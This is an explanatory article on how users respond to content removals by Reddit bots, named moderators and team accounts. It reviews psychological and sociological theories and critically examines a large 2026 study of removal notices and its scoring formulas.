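# How users respond to automated and human enforcement of online rules

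## What automated and human enforcement look like to the user

Online platforms enforce their rules about what people may post by removing content, warning users, and suspending or banning accounts. Both people and software do this work, which is usually called content moderation. When a platform acts against a user, it may show them the name of a bot, a person, or an anonymous team, or no name at all. The question is whether the name affects how users behave after losing a post, including whether they follow the rules, break them again, post less, or leave.

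Much of Reddit's enforcement happens in public. The site has more than 100,000 active communities, or subreddits. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing with the state of California, describes two layers of enforcement. Reddit's own safety teams enforce a sitewide policy, and volunteer moderators, who are ordinary users, write and enforce the rules of each subreddit.

### One post, three endings

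Suppose a user asks about a second-hand lens in a large photography subreddit. The subreddit forbids questions about prices, and the post mentions a price.

In the first version, AutoModerator removes the question. AutoModerator is a rule script that the moderators of any subreddit can program with forbidden words and patterns. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), Reddit user Chad Birch wrote it to help him moderate r/gaming, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. The script acts immediately (Guo and Caine, 2025, *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*), so the question disappears before anyone has answered it. If the moderators wrote a message to go with the rule, a comment appears under the post from an account called AutoModerator. The name and the speed suggest that nobody read the question.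 Reddit has lately added a plainer agency cue (a feature of a message that signals what kind of agent is acting). PPC Land reports that the bot policy of April 2026 introduced an [App] label for the automated accounts that Reddit permits.

In the second version, a named moderator removes the post after it has been up for an hour and received two replies. The comment underneath comes from a personal account with an ordinary username and a mark showing that its owner is speaking as a moderator, so it appears that a person looked at the question and decided to remove it. The user can click on the name, see what else that person posts, and write back.

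The third version ends with a notice from a team account, whose username contains "ModTeam". The notice may match the named moderator's word for word, but the user cannot tell which moderator acted, or whether a person acted at all. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11.8 million Reddit removal notices, describes such accounts as neither clearly human nor clearly automated.

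Sometimes users get no notice of a removal and see only a placeholder where the post was. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, quotes the placeholder: "Sorry, this post has been removed by the moderators of r/[subreddit]." It mentions neither an individual nor a tool. For comments, "[removed]" means that moderators took the text down and "[deleted]" means that the author did, as *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) explains. Users who see only these labels have very little to react to. In a statement quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, Reddit lists "unclear removals" among the "invisible barriers" that new users run into.

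### Who decided and who signed

Users see a removal decision attributed to the name on the notice, but a different person or system may have made it.

People write AutoModerator's rules. The moderators of r/NewToReddit, a subreddit for beginners, say in their guide that each community's moderators can program the script for their own needs, and that theirs comments a lot but never bans anyone. So when the script removes the question about the lens, it applies a decision about a type of post, made earlier by someone who had not seen this one. This is also why the script makes mistakes. MIT Technology Review gives the example of users discussing Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women. A keyword rule removes their posts for quoting the remark, and the users then have to ask the moderators to reinstate the posts. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) notes that moderators often end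 up reviewing what AutoModerator has deleted or flagged and dealing with the complaints. A user whose post was removed by a bot can therefore end up dealing with a person too, and may form an opinion of both.

Human enforcement also relies heavily on software. A moderator can attach a saved explanation to a removal, so a notice from a personal account may be stock text that hundreds of other users have received. The moderator may also have looked at the post only because software queued it. A notice from a team account may reflect one volunteer's snap judgement or a long argument among ten.

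Rules Hub, a tool that Reddit tested with about 700 communities before widening access in August 2026, makes automated and human enforcement even harder to tell apart. AutoModerator mostly looks for words and patterns. Rules Hub uses large language models to judge whether a post goes against the intent of a rule, as Android Authority describes it, while moderators still write the rule and choose the consequence. According to Hutchinson, moderators can have the system send an offending post to a queue, filter it, or remove it. With the queue, a model flags the post and a person makes the final decision. With automatic removal, the model's judgement is final unless somebody intervenes. If the user sees the same notice either way, it attributes the decision to the same source whether a person or the model made it.

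Zhou and colleagues classify moderators by username alone. An account with "bot" or "auto" in its name counts as a bot moderator, one with "modteam" as a team account, and everything else as a personal account. This is a crude way to identify who made a decision, and they acknowledge that it will misclassify bots with unusual names. But it captures what the user saw fairly well, because the user read the same username. It doesn't show what the user believed. Some users will know that a script is behind an ordinary-looking name, and others will assume that a moderator typed every word of a bot's message.

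Identifying cause and effect also requires distinguishing who made a decision from who it is attributed to. *Bottom-up systems at scale* observes that bots mostly handle routine cases, while people handle those that depend on intent, civility or relevance. If users behave better after a notice from a bot, the reason could be the bot's name or the easier offences that bots deal with. An experiment can hold the decision fixed and vary only the name, which isn't possible with records of real removals. European rules oblige platforms to disclose automated decisions, but a disclosure may not change what a user believes about who made the decision.

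### How much Reddit removes

Reddit reports that users shared over 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and that moderators and site administrators removed more than 150 million of them, or roughly one in fifteen. Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* covers the copyright figures from the company's later report, for January to June 2026. In that period, Reddit removed 258,855 items after complaints from rightsholders, a tiny part of the usual half-year total for all removals.

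Alsup, writing for the University of Florida's business school, puts Reddit's removals for the first half of 2025 much higher, at over 204 million posts. TorrentFreak, a news site that follows Reddit's transparency reports, says moderators and administrators removed more than 158 million items in the same six months. The lower figure is the better one to use because it is close to Reddit's total for the following half-year. That total includes comments, so the number of posts alone should be smaller still. The reason for the gap of some 46 million is unclear.

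Posts seem more likely to be removed than comments. According to MIT Technology Review, Shagun Jhaver, a researcher and Reddit moderator, and his colleagues found that about 22% of all submissions between March and October 2018, some 17.4 million posts, were later removed. If the rate is still similar, a user who starts a thread has a more than one in fifteen chance of having the post removed.

The automated share is harder to determine, and two findings seem to contradict each other. In Zhou and colleagues' data from 2021 to 2025, bots signed 86% of notices (10.16 million of 11.80 million), personal accounts 9% and team accounts 5%. But Guo and Caine, who collected moderation logs from 340 subreddits in 2019, concluded that moderation on Reddit still relies heavily on human moderators.

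The two studies draw on different records, one on removal notices and the other on moderation logs. A script can automatically attach a message to every removal, whereas a volunteer who removes forty posts in an evening may explain none of them, so bots will dominate any count of notices. Moderation logs also record actions that remove nothing. The 2019 sample leans towards small communities, while AutoModerator does most of its work in large ones. The subreddits volunteered their logs, the sample includes at most the latest 500 entries from each, and the median subreddit had about two users online at a time. The 86% therefore doesn't measure the share of removals that software makes.

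Removals in a single half-year outnumber the study's five years of notices by more than twelve to one. Some of the difference will be spam, and some users will have received a private message that the researchers could not see. Still, the notices provide evidence about attribution for only a small minority of removals, those where a person or a bot left a public comment addressed to the user.

### What the user may do next

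Compliance means continuing to post within the rules. Resistance means continuing to break the rules after a sanction. Researchers often read it as a sign of reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that one feels is threatened. Self-censorship means posting less, or avoiding certain subjects, after a sanction or for fear of one. Withdrawal is a large or complete drop in participation, whatever the motive. These definitions can be hard to apply to a log of posts and removals, because it doesn't record motives.

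Zhou and colleagues measure resistance by dividing the number of further moderation actions against a user by that number plus the user's later posts, because three removals in six posts mean something different from three in 300. They class a user as resistant if this rate is higher than that of 95% of users. But an angry user who reposts the same insult can get the same score as a confused newcomer who gets the title format wrong three times. The same conduct will also produce more "resistant" users in a strict subreddit than in a lax one, and offences that nobody catches aren't counted.

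Self-censorship is worse, since the thing to be measured is a post that nobody wrote. A user who stops mentioning politics but posts just as often about cameras leaves no trace in a count of posts. What the study measures under this name is the change in posting volume,

log ratio = log( N_after / (N_before + 1) ),

where the two Ns are the user's posts in equal periods before and after the removal, and the added 1 stands for the removed post itself. The user gets an even chance of being classed as self-censoring at a log ratio of −1.846, which works out as a fall of about 84%. Somebody with twenty posts before, counting the removed one, would have to drop to about three. That is a measure of withdrawal, and a demanding one. It registers the drop and is silent about the fear. The threshold also comes from the general population of users, 5% of whom show a fall that steep in an ordinary month.

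A user who stops posting may be afraid that the next mistake will bring a ban. Others may have been banned already, or may think the moderators are incompetent and have taken the hobby elsewhere. Many others have simply got what they came for, such as advice on which lens to buy. This last case is common on Reddit, where people open throwaway accounts for a single purpose and then abandon them. Guo and Caine cite earlier research in which 96.3% of such accounts were used three times or fewer, and their own analysis found that posts from throwaway accounts are more likely to be removed. A sample of users with removed posts will therefore contain more people than usual who were about to stop anyway.

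Finally, Zhou and colleagues calculate compliance as the probability that a user is not self-censoring multiplied by the probability that the user is not resistant. This measure counts users as compliant whether they read and accepted the rules or learned to get around them by spelling a forbidden word with a zero. Some users had hardly anything to comply with. More than half of the bots' notices, 5.6 million, concerned "account issues", meaning that the account was too new or unverified, or had too little karma, Reddit's running score of the votes a user has received. The post itself did not necessarily break any rule, and its author could only get verified, collect votes or wait.

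### Two meanings of "perceived agency"

Explanations of these reactions often appeal to perceived agency, and the phrase covers two different perceptions.

Attributed agency is how far the user thinks the enforcer has intentions and makes choices. Users attribute a good deal of it to a moderator they picture reading the question, disapproving and pressing a button. If they picture a script matching a currency sign instead, they attribute very little to the script, though perhaps quite a lot to whoever wrote the rule.

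The other is the user's sense of agency, or how far they feel in control of their conduct and able to influence the decision. This includes whether they could have seen the removal coming, whether they can fix the post, and whether there is anyone to argue with.

Both kinds of agency appear in the work of Zhou and colleagues, who treat the type of account as a cue to the enforcer's agency and interpret a sustained fall in posting as a sign of diminished agency in the user. The two can vary independently. A bot's notice that gives an exact rule ("no prices in titles") leaves the user in full control of the next attempt, while one with no reason and no reply address leaves them with none, even though the script has no more intentions in one case than in the other. Likewise, a named moderator may be open to persuasion or may have taken a dislike to the user, and is an agent either way, but the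 user has influence only in the first case. Survey questions about "agency" that don't specify whose will mix these cases together.

### Onlookers and the people sanctioned

Zhou and colleagues observe that existing research has focused on perceptions, such as trust and fairness, and much less on what users do after a removal. Many of those perceptions come from onlookers. Researchers show them a post that somebody else wrote, say that a bot or a human removed it, and ask how fair the removal was.

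An onlooker has lost nothing and answers within a minute, just after the researcher has told them who made the decision. A user whose post was removed has lost some work, quite likely thinks there was nothing wrong with it, and may not have noticed the name on the notice. That user's reaction shows over the following weeks, in what they post or don't post. The two could respond differently to the same kind of moderator. An onlooker might favour human moderators on principle because people understand context, while the sanctioned user finds a human's removal more wounding because somebody understood the post and still took it down. Or an onlooker may admire a script for treating everyone alike, while the sanctioned user wants a person to plead with.

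Behaviour and opinion can also differ within one person, since a user can resent a bot and still obey it. Onlookers change their behaviour too. In the research that Alsup describes, which followed about 10,000 Reddit users, people seemed to learn from others' removals as well as their own. A study of onlookers may therefore measure behaviour, and a survey of sanctioned users may measure only opinion.

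## Theories of why the enforcer's identity matters

Researchers mostly borrow from older work on persuasion, bargaining, factory discipline and the law to explain why a user might react better or worse to a removal by a bot than by a person. None of the founding studies for the six relevant theories involved a removed post, so applying them to a bot moderator, a personal account or a team account takes some extrapolation. Several of the theories can support more than one prediction.

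### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. It assumes that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that when something threatens or removes one of those freedoms, they often want to get it back. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then and divides the process into four steps: a freedom, a threat to it, the arousal of reactance, and an attempt to restore the freedom.

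Reactance requires a freedom that people know about and feel able to use, so a user who never expected to discuss prices in a photography subreddit loses little when a price question is removed. The strength of the reaction also depends on how important the freedom is, how severe the threat is, and what the threat implies for other freedoms. Losing one question about a lens is minor, but it can lead a user to conclude that the moderators will remove anything the user posts, which is a much bigger threat. Rosenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which more severe threats produced more reactance, but they find little research on whether it matters how many freedoms are at stake or whether a substitute is available.

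People restore a freedom most directly by doing the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage American students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also insult whoever imposed the restriction, or encourage others to break it. Counting further removals on Reddit would therefore measure only some of the reactance there. If these efforts fail, people may stop trying and feel that they have lost control, which would look like withdrawal in a log of posts.

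For decades researchers inferred reactance from behaviour like this, until Dillard and Shen compared four ways of modelling it in 2005 and found that the best combined anger and negative thoughts. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* describes the anger as feeling irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated, and the negative thoughts as disagreement with the restriction. It also reports that a meta-analysis of 20 studies supported the combination. Researchers separately measure the perceived threat to freedom, which causes the anger and negative thoughts. These then lead to a change in attitude or behaviour, which is the only step that Reddit's removal records contain.

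The theory's implications for naming the enforcer are less clear. Rosenberg and colleagues say that people feel more threatened by a source with power or authority over them, and less by one that resembles them. That would favour a named moderator, who is a fellow user, over a team account, which carries the authority of all the moderators. But a source with more authority isn't always more threatening. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, people felt a greater threat to their freedom when a mother delivered the message than when a doctor did.

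The prediction for bots is also unclear. Users have nobody to be angry with, which should make a removal easier to accept. But a script will catch the same words every time, so users can infer more about their future posts from its removals than from those of a moderator in a bad mood.

Reactance theory makes firmer predictions about wording than about the enforcer's identity. Messages with "must" and "should" reliably provoke more reactance than messages with "perhaps" and "maybe". Pavey (2021) adds that telling people what not to do restricts their sense of autonomy more, and provokes more reactance, than telling them what to do. "No prices in titles" should therefore annoy users more than "please put prices in the weekly thread", whether a bot or a moderator sends it. If bots and moderators word their notices differently, a comparison of how users react to them will partly measure the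 effect of the wording.

People can also feel reactance on someone else's behalf, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that the bodily response comes later than it does when people lose a freedom of their own. An experiment that questions onlookers immediately after they see a removal may miss some of their reactance.

### Intention

A user who pictures a moderator reading their question and deciding to remove it has somebody to blame. Economists study this kind of blame with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or reject the split, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people turn down low offers.

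*When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) examined whether responders in the ultimatum game were objecting to the split or to the person who chose it. The proposer, a third party with nothing to gain, or a roulette wheel chose how to split $10, and the game was otherwise the same. Responders stated the least they would accept. Knowt's study notes, *The Ultimatum Game*, give the figures as $2.91 when the proposer chose, $2.08 for the third party and $1.20 for the wheel.

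A simple dislike of inequality can't explain the difference. In a well-known model by Fehr and Schmidt, which Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, sets out, a responder who gets the smaller share has utility

U = y − α(A − 2y),

where A is the whole sum, y is the responder's share, and α is how much the responder minds having less than the other player. Rejecting the offer leaves both with zero, so the responder should accept whenever

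y > αA / (1 + 2α).

This condition does not depend on who chose the split. Yet reproducing Blount's figures requires an α of about 0.70 when the proposer chose the split, 0.36 when the third party did, and 0.16 when the wheel determined it. Rotemberg takes this as evidence against models of this type and argues that people reject offers out of anger at someone who has shown too little concern for others.

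Reddit moderators are usually more like the third party than the proposer, since they gain no money by removing a question. The more relevant gap is therefore between the third party ($2.08) and the roulette wheel ($1.20), which is about half the gap between the proposer and the wheel. If a user suspects a grudge, the moderator would be more like the proposer. Bots aren't quite like roulette wheels, since users may blame whoever wrote the rule.

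Later experiments with adults mostly agree with Blount. Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, found that responders rejected an unfair offer more often when a proposer had chosen it over a fair one than when a computer had. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, 45 students knew that a coin flip would decide between an even split and an 8/2 split. They rejected the 8/2 split less often than participants in a companion experiment without the coin flip.

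People also consider what else the proposer could have done. Croson and Konow's *Double Standards* (2007) describes an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders were more likely to reject an unequal offer if a fairer one had been available than if the only alternative was worse. In an exploratory analysis in *The involvement of rTPJ in intention attribution during social decision making*, participants who doubted that their partner was real rejected more of the unfair offers that had no better alternative. Users might therefore excuse a human moderator who can show that the rules left no choice more readily than they would excuse a bot.

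Children behaved differently in *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game*. When they knew how an 8/2 split had come about, they rejected it in four of five cases if a player had chosen it, and in 13 of 17 if a coin had. The samples are tiny, but almost all of the children considered the coin fair and most still refused the result. Researchers who survey users about whether a bot's decision was fair could similarly miss users who think it was fair but still refuse to accept it.

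Experiments with onlookers may also overstate how much the enforcer's intentions matter to the user whose post was removed. In Croson and Konow's own experiment, either one player or chance first divided $10 between two people. Then, without warning, either the recipient or an outsider on a fixed fee divided another $20 between the same two. The outsiders rewarded and punished the first player's behaviour more strongly than the recipients did, and moderation may work the same way.

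On this theory, bots should meet the least resistance and personal accounts the most. Team accounts should fall in between, because users know that people run them but can't tell which person to blame.

### Rules in place of orders

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner arrived at a similar prediction by studying a gypsum mine and factory between 1948 and 1951. Burawoy (1982), in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*, recounts that the old manager enforced few rules and that, after he died, his successor brought in new rules, formal punishments and closer supervision.

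Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) describes how supervisors who repeatedly tell workers what to do keep reminding them who is in charge. The workers resent this and put in less effort, so the supervisors watch them more closely, and the resentment grows. A general rule can interrupt the cycle because supervisors no longer have to give the order themselves, and when they punish someone they can point to the rule. Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued that general rules are also efficient, since officials don't need to issue specific instructions for each case (University of Minnesota Duluth, *Sociological Theory*).

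AutoModerator is more impersonal than any factory rulebook because it enforces rules automatically. A named moderator is like a supervisor standing over the worker, and a team account is like a letter from the personnel office. If Gouldner's mechanism applies to moderation, bots should have an "impersonality advantage". Reddit's removal notices can help test this prediction.

But Gouldner didn't think rules removed the conflict. As Burawoy explains, they can contain the effects of tension while the cause remains. Rules also show people the minimum they can get away with. On Reddit, for example, a user might respell a forbidden word to get past the filter.

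Where the rules came from also mattered. Management and workers had agreed on the safety rules, which Gouldner treated as a separate, consensual type of bureaucracy. The rule against absenteeism was also general and impersonal, but management enforced it through punishment, and the miners successfully resisted it. A subreddit's members might likewise accept a bot because they like the rule it enforces.

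The factory is weak evidence for a causal claim because it was a single site where several things changed together. Burawoy points to tougher competition and $1.5 million of new machinery as other reasons for the change in discipline.

Impersonal restrictions can also provoke strong reactance. *Counterfinality* describes how residents of Dade County, Florida, reacted to a 1972 ban on detergents containing phosphates, although the law didn't single anybody out. They smuggled the detergents in from neighbouring counties or bought huge quantities. People in Miami also rated phosphate detergents as more effective than people did in Tampa, the comparison city.

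### Absoluteness

Dade County's residents could avoid the ban by driving to the next county. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) argue in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people resist a restriction when there seems to be a way out of it, and otherwise talk themselves into accepting it. The paper defines an absolute restriction as one that is complete, certain and permanent.

Their first study had 76 undergraduates, all of whom read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. The control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain liked it more (β = 0.26, p = 0.04). Those who thought it could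 still fail liked it less (β = −0.18, p = 0.06), though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Both effects appeared among frequent drivers, with coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40, but not among students who rarely drove.

One possible explanation was that a law seems worse when it might not pass. The second study tested this by describing to 258 Americans a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain to pass, participants valued using a phone while driving less if the ban was American than if it was Indian. When the ban was likely but uncertain, they valued phone use more if the ban was American. The doubt about whether the law would pass was the same for both countries, so it alone can't explain the difference.

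These are opinions about proposed laws, from people who had faced no punishment. The effect may also be hard to reproduce in other settings. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, an experiment on an environmental initiative, neither an absolute nor a relative mandate produced significantly more reactance than a voluntary version.

Resistance may also fade once a rule is in force. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) studied this in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, using experiments and surveys on workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat-belt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands. According to Becker (2025), half of the participants in the experiments considered a measure about to start, and the other half were told it had been in place for a year. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*,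 an abstract of the research, reports samples of 49,674 people for the surveys and 4,629 for six preregistered experiments.

People reacted more negatively before the measures than after. The researchers attribute this to people focusing on what they personally will lose when they face a change, and later paying more attention to the benefits for society. Laurin and colleagues' explanation is somewhat different, since their participants warmed to a restriction that was certain to come before it started. BPS Research Digest's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* notes that the research didn't account for trust in government. On Reddit the equivalent would be trust in the moderators, which probably varies a lot between subreddits.

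Even a long-standing subreddit rule can be new to the user who breaks it. If resistance fades as users gain experience with a rule, newcomers should react worse than regulars whether a human or a bot enforces it. Resistance to a newly installed bot could also decline because users get used to the rules it enforces, even if they like bots no more than before.

None of these experiments tested whether bots seem less negotiable to users. They might, because users can't plead with a script, and it responds the same way every time. A named moderator might relent, while a team account gives the user no individual to persuade. But users who have had posts reinstated, or who know how to get past the filter, may see a bot's removal as the least final of the three. Laurin and colleagues suggest that whether a restriction seems absolute may matter more than whether it is.

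Even if users do see bots as immovable, they may resist less without complying. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, people are most motivated to restore a freedom when doing so looks moderately difficult, and less motivated when it looks impossible. Some will decide that the rule was sensible. Others will give up, and on Reddit that can mean leaving, which the drivers in Laurin's study could not easily do.

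### Agency cues

Users may treat a bot much as they treat a person, although the arguments for bots mostly assume that they don't. In *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber showed that people apply social rules to computers while knowing that they are machines. In one experiment, participants rated a computer more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to avoid being rude. If users respond to moderation bots in this way, a curt notice from AutoModerator could offend them about as much as one from a human moderator.

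S. Shyam Sundar's HAII-TIME framework (2020) describes two ways in which an AI system's apparent agency can affect users. On the cue route, a label brings existing beliefs about machines to mind. The name "AutoModerator" or Reddit's [App] label could do this before the user has read the notice. On the action route, users respond to what they can do with the system, such as correcting or overruling it. A notice that lets the user fix and resubmit a post would work this way.

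A label can trigger beliefs such as the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut that machines are accurate and impartial but miss nuance. This implies that the best enforcer depends on the offence. A bot should seem well suited to spotting a price in a title, but badly suited to deciding whether a joke was an insult. Team accounts give only a weak cue about whether a human or a bot acted, so users may rely on what they already believe about the subreddit.

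All of this requires users to notice the cue. Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, showed 328 people videos of someone using eight kinds of app, including a social media feed. For half of them, an icon and a line of text indicated that the app used AI. The label made no difference to how much autonomy participants thought the user had (B = −0.0003, on a five-point scale).

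But the label barely changed whether participants thought AI was present. Those who saw it rated the presence of AI at 3.90 out of 5, and the others rated it at 3.76, so most had assumed that AI was involved anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a cue that people do notice. The participants had also only watched someone else use the app.

Sankaran and colleagues cite earlier work by Pizzi and others, which found that people felt more reactance towards digital assistants that didn't seem human, especially when the assistant started the interaction. This suggests that users may react worse to removal bots, which always start the interaction.

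### Procedural justice and self-determination

The procedural justice model, associated with the Yale psychologist Tom Tyler, holds that people cooperate more willingly with authorities when they consider the process fair. This would explain why a person can lose a court case and still respect the court. Katsaros, Kim and Tyler apply the model to online moderation. They argue that platforms mostly rely on sanctions to deter people and would gain from procedures that encourage users to take responsibility for following the rules. They discuss giving users a voice, explaining decisions to them and treating them with respect.

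Self-determination theory offers a reason this could change behaviour. In Sankaran and colleagues' summary, people act autonomously when they consciously initiate and endorse what they do. Users who avoid mentioning prices only because a filter will catch them haven't endorsed the rule, and they may start mentioning them again if the filter is removed. Users might adopt the rule as their own if they understand that price questions were crowding out everything else.

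Bots give users little voice, because a script that matches words doesn't consider a reply. Stock text may not feel very respectful either, but a script can give an explanation every time. On this theory, a named moderator who explains the decision and answers questions should do best, but one who removes a post without a word has no advantage over a bot. How well a team account does depends largely on whether anybody answers users' questions.

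Katsaros and colleagues conclude that algorithms and procedural justice don't inherently conflict, and that designers can build the features procedural justice requires into automated decisions. They add that designers need to understand what people like and dislike about algorithms to do this. Their review shows that automated decisions can have these features in principle, but not that the bots now working on Reddit have them.

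Some of the necessary features are easy to include. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which a health message caused less reactance when it offered two ways to comply (wearing sunscreen or protective clothing) instead of one. A bot could similarly invite the user to delete the price or move the question to another thread. They also recommend reminding people that the choice is theirs, but this would make little sense in a notice about a post that has already been removed.

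Explanations may help only if users can act on them. In Sankaran and colleagues' experiment, explanations had no significant effect on perceived autonomy across the eight apps (B = 0.04, p = 0.09). They did help with the navigation app, where the reason for a suggestion was relevant to what the user did next. Similarly, a user whose post is removed can act on "your title contains a price" but not on "your account is too new."

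### Where the theories disagree

Absoluteness and procedural justice differ most clearly in their predictions about appeals. Adding an appeal link to a notice should increase resistance according to absoluteness, because people resist restrictions that might still be reversed, but should increase compliance according to procedural justice, because people want a voice. An experiment could test this by giving the link to a random half of users and keeping the bot's name and the wording the same for everyone.

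The intention and impersonal-enforcement accounts are harder to separate, because both predict less friction with bots than with named moderators. The useful comparison is a named moderator who only applies a general rule. Gouldner's account of impersonal enforcement suggests that the rule should remove much of the friction. On the intention account, it should help only if the user believes the moderator had no choice.

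| Theory | Bot moderator | Personal account | Team account | Observation that would set the theory apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Less anger if nobody seems to be exerting power; more if the user expects every future post to be caught | Less threat from a fellow user; more from someone with an apparent grudge | More threat, from the authority of the whole team | Perceived threat, then anger and negative thoughts, come before resistance; harsher wording raises all of them under any name |
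| Intention | Least resistance | Most resistance, unless the moderator had no choice | In between | The bot's advantage shrinks when the notice names the person who wrote the rule |
| Impersonal enforcement | Least resistance | Most resistance | Close to the bot | A named moderator who cites a general rule does about as well as a bot, even with discretion over whether to apply it |
| Absoluteness | Little resistance if the removal looks final; more if the user knows a way round it | Most resistance, because a person might relent | Little resistance if there seems to be nobody to persuade | An appeal link increases resistance under any name |
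| Agency cues | Better reactions for clear-cut offences, worse for tone or context | Better reactions for tone or context | Little effect, because the cue is ambiguous | The better enforcer changes with the offence, and the name has no effect on users who didn't notice it |
| Procedural justice and self-determination | Least compliance without a reason or a reply; close to a person with both | Most compliance if the moderator explains and listens | Depends on whether anyone answers | An appeal link and a usable reason increase compliance under any name |

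## Reddit removal notices from bots, named moderators and team accounts, 2021 to 2025

Bots, named moderators and team accounts all send removal notices on Reddit, so researchers can use the notices to test some of these predictions. Zhou and colleagues compared what users posted before and after receiving 11,795,036 of these notices. Every recipient had a post removed, but recipients were not randomly assigned to a bot or a person, so the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the name on the notice.

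Users who received a removal notice from a bot kept up their posting better than users who received one from a named moderator or a team account. The researchers attribute this difference to how users see the enforcer, but much of it could instead come from which users bots deal with and how the study scores those users.

### Finding the notices

The researchers started from an archive of Reddit comments and kept those that moderators had posted in their official role. They searched these for words that indicate a removal, dropped generic welcome messages, and required each notice to contain a username so that they could link it to the user it addressed. They then sorted the notices by reason, using a keyword list that they expanded as they went, and grouped the reasons into categories such as "formatting or structure".

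Requiring notices to include a username probably leaves out many of them. A moderator replying under a post doesn't need to type the post author's name, whereas a script can insert it every time. The remaining notices from personal accounts may therefore be mostly saved text. That would help the comparison in one respect, since bots and people would both be sending templates, but the results may not apply to moderators who write to users in their own words.

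Bots sent notices in 51,738 subreddits, personal accounts in 7,964 and team accounts in 1,559. At least 42,000 subreddits therefore had notices only from bots, so comparing enforcers partly means comparing communities. The study's total of 9,285,410 users is the sum of the three groups, so anyone who received notices from both a bot and a named moderator is counted twice.

### Scoring the users

The self-censorship score starts from the log ratio described earlier, ln(N_after / (N_before + 1)). A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

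self-censorship = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443 × (log ratio + 1.846))).

The slope of 1.443 determines how quickly the score changes on either side of the threshold, −1.846. Zhou and colleagues derived the slope from ordinary monthly changes in how much Reddit users post. The middle half of these changes spans about 1.386 on the log scale, the distance between halving one's posts and doubling them.

For a user with nine posts before the removal and four after it, the removed post brings the first count to ten, so the log ratio is ln(4/10) = −0.92. Adding 1.846 gives 0.93, multiplying by 1.443 gives 1.34, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^1.34), or about 0.21. The table adds two other users and assumes that none of the three had another post removed.

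| Posts before | Posts after | Log ratio | Self-censorship | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | −0.92 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 1 | −2.30 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The last two users each posted once after the removal, but their scores are very different. The newcomer had no earlier posts, so a single later post counts as no decline. The score would be the same even if this person had planned to post every day but was discouraged.

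Resistance is scored with a separate sigmoid. Its input is r, the rate of further moderation actions described earlier, and its threshold is 0.5. More than three quarters of users had no further removals, so the usual method of setting the slope would have meant dividing by a range of zero. The researchers substituted a range of 0.1, which gives a slope of 20, as their text explains. The printed equation has 0.2 instead, which must be a misprint, because a user with no further removals would then score 0.475. A slope of 20 gives that user 0.000045, the median the study reports.

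A slope of 20 makes the resistance score close to an on/off switch, so small differences in counting matter, and the definition leaves unclear whether the post count includes removed posts. If it does, a user with three of six posts removed has an r of 3/9, because the denominator counts the removals twice, and a score of only about 0.03. If the count covers only the three posts that survived, r is 3/6 and the score is 0.5.

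The study calculates compliance as (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance). Resistance is almost zero for most users, so their compliance is almost exactly one minus their self-censorship. The study's two main findings, that bots' notices are associated with less self-censorship and with more compliance, are therefore largely the same finding. The formula also gives a lower compliance score to users who respond reasonably to a removal by reading the rules, thinking harder and posting half as often, even if they never break a rule again.

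### Posting and repeat removals after each kind of notice

Average self-censorship was lowest after notices from bots and highest after notices from team accounts. Compliance ran in the opposite order.

| Difference in average score | Bot and team account | Bot and personal account | Team account and personal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Bot lower by 0.085 | Bot lower by 0.072 | Team higher by 0.013 |
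| Compliance | Bot higher by 0.078 | Bot higher by 0.045 | Team lower by 0.033 |
| Resistance | Bot higher by 0.004 | Bot higher by 0.026 | Team higher by 0.022 |

A gap of 0.085 is a difference between average scores and doesn't mean that an extra 8.5% of users censored themselves. Fairly ordinary changes in posting can produce it, since a user who posts as much as before scores 0.07 and one whose posting halves scores 0.16. All the differences are statistically significant, but with almost 12 million notices nearly any difference would be.

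Zhou and colleagues summarise the resistance results the other way round, reporting less resistance after notices from bots than after those from personal accounts. The averages in their appendix contradict this summary if the signs mean the same thing as they do for the other two measures. The compliance results confirm that they do. If users notified by bots had been both less self-censoring and less resistant than those notified by personal accounts, the two differences would have added up to a compliance gap of about 0.09. The reported gap is half that, which fits only if somewhat higher resistance offset part of the gain from lower self-censorship.

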